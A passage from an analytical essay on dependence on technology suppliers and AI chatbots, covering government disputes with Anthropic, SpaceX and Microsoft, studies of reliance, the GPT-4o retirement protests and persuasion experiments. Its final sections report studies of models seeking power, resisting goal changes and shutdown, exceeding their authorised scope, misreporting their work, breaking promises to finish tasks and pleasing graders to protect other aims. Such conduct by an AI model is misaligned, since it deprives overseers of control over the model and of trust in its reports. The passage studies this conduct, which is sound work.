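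If Lin is right about the government's motives, the government behaved more like a patron than Anthropic did. It controlled a benefit, its contracts, and withdrew it from a company that had publicly criticised it. It also tried to stop other firms from dealing with that company. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. In an internal memo, Amodei blamed the ban partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon was only a customer rejecting a contract term it found unacceptable.

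Other suppliers saw what could happen to a company that refused, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, although Amodei told his staff that its promised safeguards were "safety theater". By early March the Pentagon had also brought xAI onto its classified systems and was trying to add Google. A supplier has little chance of imposing a condition on a government when several eager competitors don't insist on it too.

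### Satellites over Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate and to guide drones. Ukraine's alternatives to Starlink were far worse. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink didn't work. Musk refused an emergency request to activate it there.

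Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there, and that agreeing to Ukraine's request to turn it on would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Musk's decision had allowed Russian ships to keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region, in the same month as the Crimean request. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

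Even on Musk's version of events, one businessman decided whether an army could carry out an attack. Hegseth later accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of veto, but SpaceX was much better placed than Anthropic to exercise it, because it can switch terminals on and off remotely and choose where they work without Ukraine's agreement. Musk asked for nothing in return, however, and used his control to stop an operation he thought too dangerous rather than to gain support.

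In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. That made the supply less dependent on Musk's personal judgment, but gave the US government more influence over it. In February 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it didn't sign a minerals agreement. Musk called the report false. In March he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse without Starlink, but promised never to switch it off or use it as a bargaining chip.

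Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April, on better terms than the first American draft offered. If Reuters' sources were right, Starlink may have influenced that decision, but nobody can say by how much. The United States also supplied Ukraine with weapons and intelligence, and had briefly suspended both in March. Any threat would have come from a government using a company's service, regardless of what the company wanted.

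### Microsoft's customers in The Hague and Israel

In February 2025 the United States put pressure on the International Criminal Court in The Hague by imposing sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. It didn't need companies to cooperate voluntarily, because American companies that provide services to a person under sanctions risk prosecution. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

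Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That is compatible with Khan's disconnection, since one official could lose his account while the court kept its service. The threat to the court was still clear, because its reliance on Microsoft could become a weakness even if Microsoft wanted nothing from it.

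In July the court's judges rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned organisation. The sanctions had given the court a reason to leave Microsoft, and European governments could leave for the same reason.

In September 2025 Microsoft, on its own initiative, disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The *Guardian* and its partners had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company acted after protests by employees and an investigation that supported parts of the report.

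By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands and was planning to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the decision did not damage the military's capabilities. Microsoft couldn't stop the surveillance by ending its own part in it. Stored recordings are much easier to move than software built around one company's tools.

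### The Navy stays where it is

A government can remain tied to a supplier even when it wants more choice and nobody has threatened it. In December 2022 the Pentagon opened its main cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, later justified buying more of Microsoft's Azure cloud without a competition on the grounds that it had built its systems on services specific to Azure. Rebuilding them for another cloud would have taken years.

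Microsoft is not publicly known to have asked the Navy for anything political, but the Navy's dependence probably lets it charge more than it could if the Navy were free to leave. The case also helps explain why the Pentagon's four AI contracts gave the Pentagon so little protection. A contract gives a customer the right to use another supplier, but somebody still has to build a system that works with the new supplier.

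### Rules that make it easier to leave

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, aims to make it easier to switch cloud providers. A provider must let a customer leave with no more than two months' notice and normally complete the transfer within 30 days after that, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must hand over the customer's data in a usable form, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the transfer. Providers of basic computing and storage must also help customers get comparable results from the new service.

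These rules cover many AI services that run in the cloud, but they lower only some of the costs that the Pentagon faced. They don't reduce the cost of retraining staff, testing a new model or rewriting prompts. The law also lets providers withhold their own trade secrets, and a customer has no right to take the model. If moving a ministry's AI systems cost €20 million, including €1 million in transfer fees, the ministry would still have to pay €19 million after the law abolished the fees. A provider can also charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

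In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to protect themselves from lock-in before they sign contracts for AI. It said the contracts should let agencies take data and models elsewhere, require suppliers to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system, and make prices clear. Knowledge transfer addresses the loss of staff skills, which the Data Act mostly misses, but it works only if the agency keeps people who can use the knowledge. The guidance excludes national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

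Both sets of rules make leaving easier for customers who have somewhere to go, but neither guarantees that a supplier will keep serving a customer it wants to drop, or that a foreign government will let the supplier do so. A customer that fears a sudden cut-off would need a right to continued service during the transition and a way to enforce it, which some customers lack. The International Criminal Court, for example, couldn't threaten Microsoft with prosecution as Trump could threaten Anthropic.

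Using several suppliers from the start is more expensive but covers more of these costs. If a tax office runs a tenth of its work on a second model, it pays for two sets of security checks and trains some staff twice, but it learns which prompts and workflows fail on that model before it has to depend on it. A second supplier protects the office from one company's demands, but not from a government with authority over all its suppliers. A European ministry with contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have three suppliers that must comply with the same American sanctions.

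### Models that nobody can withdraw

National AI programmes try to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers by creating one at home. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), training data and code are all public. A Swiss ministry can run it without any foreign company's permission. However, Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, and the centre trained it on American chips. A national programme can therefore free a government from a foreign AI company but still leave it dependent on a foreign chip maker, although chips already installed keep working if new deliveries stop. It also shifts some power to whoever controls the programme at home, so it does little to reassure citizens who fear their own government.

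Any organisation with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, including one made abroad. The best of these models trail the best closed ones by some months. This limits what a customer loses if a closed provider cuts it off, because a customer with the machines and people to run a replacement can fall back to roughly what the leading models could do several months earlier. That may be almost as good for drafting letters or checking tax returns. But a few months could matter a great deal when defending a network against someone who has the newest model, which may be one reason American agencies wanted Mythos from a company the president had banned.

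Falling back on an open model works much better if the customer prepares for it. An open model doesn't come with the ministry's workflows, security approvals or trained staff, and renting computers to run it may leave the ministry dependent on the same cloud companies again. The customer also has to trust whoever trained the model. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which can't switch off a downloaded copy but could have trained in unwanted behaviour, the same worry Michael had about Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the American government's review of new models exempts open ones. An executive briefed on the policy said this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

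Customers who use open models also depend on developers continuing to release them. If developers stopped, customers could keep every model they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind closed ones, and closed providers would slowly gain leverage.

### Who gave way

The table compares the disputes, and includes the Navy as a case of dependence without any political demand.

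| Case | Who could cut off the service | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic could refuse new models but not disable delivered ones | Two limits on military use | Neither side gave way, and the Pentagon changed suppliers |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX | No Starlink coverage for an attack | Ukraine had to do without |
| Starlink and minerals, 2025 (Musk denies the report) | The US government, through SpaceX | A minerals agreement | Ukraine signed on improved terms, under several kinds of pressure |
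| Microsoft and the International Criminal Court, 2025 | The US government, through sanctions | An end to the court's cases against Israelis and Americans | The court kept its warrants and began replacing Microsoft's software |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | An end to mass surveillance on its cloud | The unit moved its data |
| Microsoft and the US Navy | Microsoft, in principle | Nothing political | The Navy stayed |

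The customers with workable alternatives left their suppliers or began to. Ukraine had no other satellite network of comparable size, and it was the only customer that had to accept a supplier's decision about the customer's own operations. This fits the idea that suppliers have less power over customers who can leave, but the cases differ in many other ways. For example, Ukraine was fighting for survival, and its government had no authority over SpaceX.

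The supplier often didn't have the most power. In the minerals talks and the sanctions on the court, the pressure came, or reportedly came, from the American government. In the Anthropic case, the same government could damage Anthropic's sales to other customers, while Anthropic could do little to a model it had already delivered. A company can have a lot of leverage over foreign customers but very little over the government that regulates it.

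None of these suppliers is known to have turned a government's dependence into lasting political power. Musk came closest when he took a senior role in Trump's administration in early 2025. But he had spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans win the 2024 elections, which explains the appointment better than the government's need for his rockets and satellites does. That need may have protected him when he and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump didn't carry out his, as each depended on the other. Musk kept his contracts but lost his influence over policy, at least for a time.

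## Studies of how far people depend on AI services

The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace Claude. Private users can open an account with another chatbot in minutes, though they have no lawyers, no second supplier on contract and no say in the terms. It is harder to tell how much they would lose by leaving their old one.

### More than a billion users

OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and now has more than 1 billion monthly users, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These figures can't be added together, because many people use both apps, or compared directly, because monthly counts include people who use an app less than once a week. Businesses are also buying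 more AI. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, mainly because of demand for AI.

A service can have hundreds of millions of users who depend on it very little. Early in 2026, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million subscribers, so about 17 users in 18 paid nothing. Some of them would presumably not mind much if the service vanished. Others may be unable to afford a subscription, and losing the free version could hurt them badly.

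People keep using a chatbot for different reasons, and the provider's hold over them depends on the reason. A man who asks for recipes because it is quicker than opening a cookbook uses it for convenience. Once he stops thinking of the cookbook, he has a habit, which might take a few irritating weeks to break. He is attached if he would miss this particular chatbot even if another gave him the same recipes. A blind woman who relies on a chatbot to read her letters uses it out of need.

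Need and attachment have different effects in the earlier model, where a client can replace a share $s$ of a benefit elsewhere. The blind woman would lose a lot without the service, but several companies may be able to read her letters equally well, so $s$ could be close to 1. The attached man would lose less in practical terms, but no rival can supply what he would miss.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

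*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI of how chatbot use affects emotional dependence. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. To measure emotional dependence, they asked how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they thought they needed it. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 (least dependent) to 5.

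People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day finished the month more dependent on it. They were also lonelier and saw less of other people. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the long conversations. Participants who were more dependent at the start also tended to be more dependent at the end.

The randomised comparisons give firmer evidence. Surprisingly, people assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, dependence rose faster with time for those assigned impersonal topics, such as how history shaped modern technology. Ordinary practical use may therefore create reliance at least as easily as confiding in a chatbot does.

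The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people more dependent. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the results are a poor guide to people who work with AI all day. The researchers also didn't take the chatbot away to see what happened. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and the removal of that model five months later caused the largest protest by AI users so far.

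### Reliance in real conversations

Records of real conversations include people who rely on AI far more than anyone in the trial. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The team used Claude to rate each conversation for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The risk of false beliefs was severe most often, in 0.076% of conversations, or fewer than one in 1,000.

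The team rated reliance separately and found 3,850 conversations in which the user had at least some difficulty functioning without AI or became distressed when it was unavailable. If those were all the cases in the sample, they made up about one in 390 conversations. In the severe cases, people asked Claude about almost everything before doing it, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching their message limit, and some dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful.

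These are counts of conversations, and one very dependent person might account for dozens. Other kinds of dependence would hardly appear in them. An accountant who can no longer do her job without AI has no reason to mention it while checking a spreadsheet, and the first stage of the analysis filtered out purely technical exchanges. The ratings were also fairly rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case that Claude marked as "mild" would count as agreement.

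Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk became more common, especially after May 2025, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings could therefore make people more reliant without intending to, and its customers would report being satisfied, much like the labourers in Maharashtra.

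This study counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if it affects people's ability to see the world accurately and act on their values. The researchers give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still go where she wants, so by their definition she isn't disempowered. But she has lost her alternative to GPS, so whoever controls the satellite signal could leave her stranded.

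### Doctors who stop practising unaided

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working without AI after using it. That study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. It compared procedures done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

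The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study didn't assign procedures at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even so, a fall of this kind would make doctors much more dependent on the software. Suppose doctors using the software find adenomas in 32% of patients. Without it, their rate would have been 3.6 points lower before they started using it, and 9.6 points lower after their own skill had declined. Their dependence would have more than doubled even though the software was no better.

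A smaller study, however, followed six doctors and found that training with such software improved the quality of their later colonoscopies (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Experienced doctors may lose a skill that beginners are still acquiring, but six people are too few to establish this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials suggested the software would find more adenomas, but more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this. If the benefit is small, a hospital that gave up the software would mainly need to get its doctors back into practice.

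A doctor who has lost the skill depends on this kind of software, but not necessarily on the company that sold it. If a rival's product is as good, the hospital can switch to it without its doctors having to relearn the skill.

### A month without ChatGPT

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from the service for about four weeks. To measure how losing access affected programmers, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared code that Italians and other Europeans posted on GitHub. In a first analysis of about 8,000 users, Italians' output fell by roughly half for two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that bypass such blocks.

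In a larger analysis of more than 36,000 users, the same economists instead found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither result suggests that Italian programmers badly needed ChatGPT in 2023. But they had used it for only a few months, and it could do far less then. A programmer who now hands whole projects to AI agents would probably lose much more without them, at least until she signed up with another company.

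### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and took the old model away from most users. Thousands of them protested within hours, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

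In a notice dated 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that it had improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The second protest was larger than the first, but it failed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that during a podcast appearance by Altman, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. Some users built their own versions of the chatbot through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside software use its models. GPT-4o will also leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January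 14* (2026).

The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. Many supporters joined a Reddit question session with Altman to complain that newer models had become stupider. One long-standing campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, without its training data or methods, so that the company would no longer have to run it. Users could then depend less on OpenAI for the model, much as a water tank in the Brazilian trial made households less dependent on deliveries.

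### How many people took part

Lai counted 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X, from 381 accounts, over nine days in August 2025. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. The visible campaign on X seems to have involved a few thousand people, though some may run several accounts and others protested only on Reddit or by signing petitions.

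Many more people were still using GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez converted OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users into about 100,000 people a day by assuming 100 million daily users. The same percentage of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at around that time is 900,000. The percentage was small partly because people without a subscription could no longer choose GPT-4o. The two estimates are equal to 0.2% and 1.8% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers.

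In August 2025 a small group of customers got OpenAI to change a policy within a week, but the change lasted only six months. Their request cost OpenAI fairly little, and some of them were paying for what they wanted. By February 2026 the company had decided that the remaining users were not worth the trouble, and a much larger number of posts did not change that decision.

### A model, a persona or a company

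In Lai's sample, 13% of posts described practical dependence on the model, 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% did both. One creative professional called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a similar mix of comments, including those of a Japanese user who cried all morning over a lost friend and an English-speaking user who complained that the new model contradicted itself.

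Wu looked for the reasons people gave. Among the 22,879 posts that gave one, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Another 28% argued that nothing else could replace it. (Many posts gave two reasons. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the protest was about, did the sorting.)

Grief was clearly part of the protest, but these figures fit poorly with the view, raised in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), that it was a grief reaction rather than a reasoned judgment about what the new models could do. People also objected to having the choice made for them. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent pulling away a child's plate. Lai argues that this objection turned private complaints into a joint campaign. The evidence is a link between two kinds of language in the same posts, so the anger about choice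 may have come after the decision to campaign.

Very little of this loyalty went to OpenAI. The most common subject in Wu's collection was how the company had handled the affair and whether users could trust it. Some people were loyal to a character they had developed with the model. "I lost Solace today," wrote a user who had no access to GPT-4o on a work account. Such a character may be portable. The researcher Jaime Banks found that when the app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on another service, while others mourned them as dead. A company has less power over users who think they can take their companion elsewhere.

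Later protests suggest that familiarity matters as much as anything special about GPT-4o. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November 2026 users called the model's retirement painful and its replacement inferior. That month a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asked OpenAI to keep an older voice mode that it plans to retire on 11 December. The petition mentions people who depend on this mode for work, study and accessibility. A change that other users find annoying can remove the only version that a user with a disability is able to use.

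*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, much as Argentine municipal employees campaigned for their mayor. In this case, though, the model's defenders were opposing OpenAI, which controlled it, and OpenAI won. If a regulator had ordered the retirement, the same people would have been OpenAI's allies.

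### How easily users can leave

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 35% of participants used other general assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more than a few times a week. The participants had volunteered for a study of chatbots in early 2025 or before, so they may not be typical, but many people evidently had an alternative. Gemini's growth since then shows that a late starter can attract hundreds of millions of users. According to US media reports cited by CTV News, OpenAI reached 1 billion users later than it had expected, after rivals became more competitive.

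The figures on time spent look worse for competition. Early in 2026 OpenAI reported that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined. Most users could leave, but at that point few had moved the bulk of their use elsewhere. They may have thought ChatGPT was better, or they may never have compared it with a rival. A user who has never tried a rival is easier to threaten with losing the service than one who has, because she may overestimate what she would lose.

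Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. The protesters may still have had alternatives, because people who found a good replacement had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag and would have dropped out of the count. One user in Lai's sample was considering a switch: "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini."

A user who leaves ChatGPT also loses what it has learned about her, such as years of notes on her health, business and family, unless she can take them to a rival. Wu found that only 11% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited personal support and shared history. That share could grow as chatbots remember more. If it does, rules that let people move their data to another provider would protect them better than a large number of competitors would.

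### What a provider could ask of its users

No AI company is publicly known to have made an ordinary user's access, price or quality of service depend on their vote, party or political statements. American companies don't offer their chatbots in some countries, including China and Russia, but these restrictions depend on where people live and don't require their political support. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, it asked users for nothing political in return.

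Researchers could test for hidden discrimination by opening accounts that differ only in the politics their owners express, sending each the same requests, and comparing the answers. They would need many repetitions, since a chatbot's answers to the same request vary. They could also miss a provider that discriminated only against real people with long histories.

A provider would have almost no bargaining power over users who depend on it only for convenience, and not much more over those who depend on it out of habit. But even a small loss can add up. Suppose a chatbot is worth €30 a month to a user, and a free rival would give her nine-tenths of that value. Losing the chatbot would cost her €3 a month, or €144 over a four-year term, which is probably more than a bag of food is worth to her. The provider couldn't see how she voted, but it could see whether she had signed a petition or sent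 a letter through its app. These take so little effort that a modest threat, or even a polite request, might be enough to persuade her.

A provider could demand more of people who need its service, but mainly where no other company can meet that need. Attachment is the most promising kind of dependence for a provider that wants public support, since no competitor can supply the same companion, and the GPT-4o campaign showed that attached users will work for months without pay. It is hard to use as a threat, because a company that told people to back a law or lose their companion would give thousands of organised and articulate users a reason to campaign against it. Telling them that somebody else was trying to take the companion away would work better.

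## Tests of whether AI models seek or use influence

A company can turn its customers' dependence into political power whatever its AI model is like. But a model that sought influence for itself could act as a patron without its owner's consent, and one that refused to help with its owner's political schemes would hinder them. Researchers have tested how well models persuade people, whom they favour, and what they do when a task gives them a chance to gain power or cheat.

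### Changing minds by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Researchers told the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

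Personalising arguments to the user added less than half a point to their persuasiveness on average. A provider's data on its users may therefore be more useful for identifying its supporters than for persuading other users, although the models had only a few facts about each person, not years of conversations. Supplying a lot of information worked much better. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

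AI can now persuade people better than professionals can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from writing faster and writing more, because it did no better than coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

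Political power often depends more on what people do than on what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. In the first experiment, people also gave about 5 percentage points more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition. An AI provider whose users already liked it could probably get many of them to sign something, and some to give a little money, but the researchers tested only fairly small requests.

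### How long persuasion lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the team that tested the debaters contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

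A service that people use every week could repeat the conversation. Suppose a chatbot raises the subject once a month, each conversation moves a user's opinion by 12 points, and 40% of the total shift remains when the next one begins. Her opinion would eventually alternate between 20 points from where it started, just after each conversation, and 8 points, just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which seems optimistic. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a user who came for help with her taxes might close the app.

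*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive model, which gave them some protection. However, a provider that wanted to persuade its users would have little reason to show them such a warning.

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to argue for a position, so the results measure ability, not inclination. The experiments also didn't involve dependence, since nobody stood to lose a service by disagreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion and dependence could combine if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, because the companies supplying those models could decide which positions they will argue for. A party that had replaced its canvassers with AI would then have something to lose by annoying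 its supplier.

### Whom models favour

A model might favour its own developer without being asked to. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test that asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2035. The question came with a social media post, and the AI company tagged in the post varied. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. These differences are small and point in different directions, so they don't suggest that developers generally build in a preference for themselves.

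*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found much larger effects using word associations. Models linked positive words more strongly with the developer of whichever model they were told they were. When told they were Kingo, a fictional model, they preferred its fictional developer, Ramp AI. The preference therefore depended on a name in the instructions, so anyone who rents a model and renames it might find that it favors them too. However, a model that shows this bias in word associations might still give every customer the same help.

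*PowerBench* (2026) tests whether a model's help with shifting power depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, whom the request would affect, and whether a person or another AI agent is asking. It also cites a study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable towards authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. This happened with both American and Chinese models. American companies are unlikely to have wanted this shift, so it probably came from the models' training text.

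None of these studies compares the help that supporters and opponents of the same party receive, which would be the most direct test for an AI patron. Even a clear difference would not be enough to show clientelism. If a model gave conservatives worse legal advice than progressives, that would be discrimination, but it would be clientelism only if conservatives knew they could get better advice by changing sides.

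### Seeking power at work

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks. They checked whether the models acquired resources they didn't need, gave themselves more autonomy, protected themselves from shutdown or hid what they were doing. After correcting for grading errors, Azarm and Wei estimated that models sought power in 0% to about 5% of tasks, depending on the model. When they told models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so the low figures aren't due to the test missing obvious cases.

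An agent that does 200 tasks a day and oversteps in only 1% of them still does so twice a day, although most of these cases may be trivial. Azarm and Wei found other problems more pronounced than power-seeking, including resistance to changes in the model's goals. This resistance matters here because a system that resists change would benefit from having people who will defend it.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found problems that would matter in a broker. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A party worker with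 those faults could give food meant for voters to her cousins and tell the party that voters had received it. Neither fault shows that the model wanted political influence. The decision shows that a developer can find such problems before release and withhold a model because of them.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

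In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is guided by its developers' wishes or by its score. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. A model guided by its developers' wishes should follow the leaders in both cases, while one guided by its score should follow the grader.

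In one test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish its task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. These versions had no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that the public used, and the trend was weaker on some other tasks.

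A model that aims only for a high score has no obvious reason to seek voters' support. But developers also train models on users' ratings, and in the study of Claude conversations described earlier, users gave more approval to the conversations most likely to mislead or disempower them. A model that learned to win approval could become popular and make its users rely on it without any plan to gain power.

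Højmark and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, in which a model might seek the grader's approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself until it has more influence. Once graders could no longer affect it, the model would have no reason to keep pleasing them. The developer would then face the same commitment problem as a voter whose candidate has already won. Their test can't distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

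### Models that suspect a test

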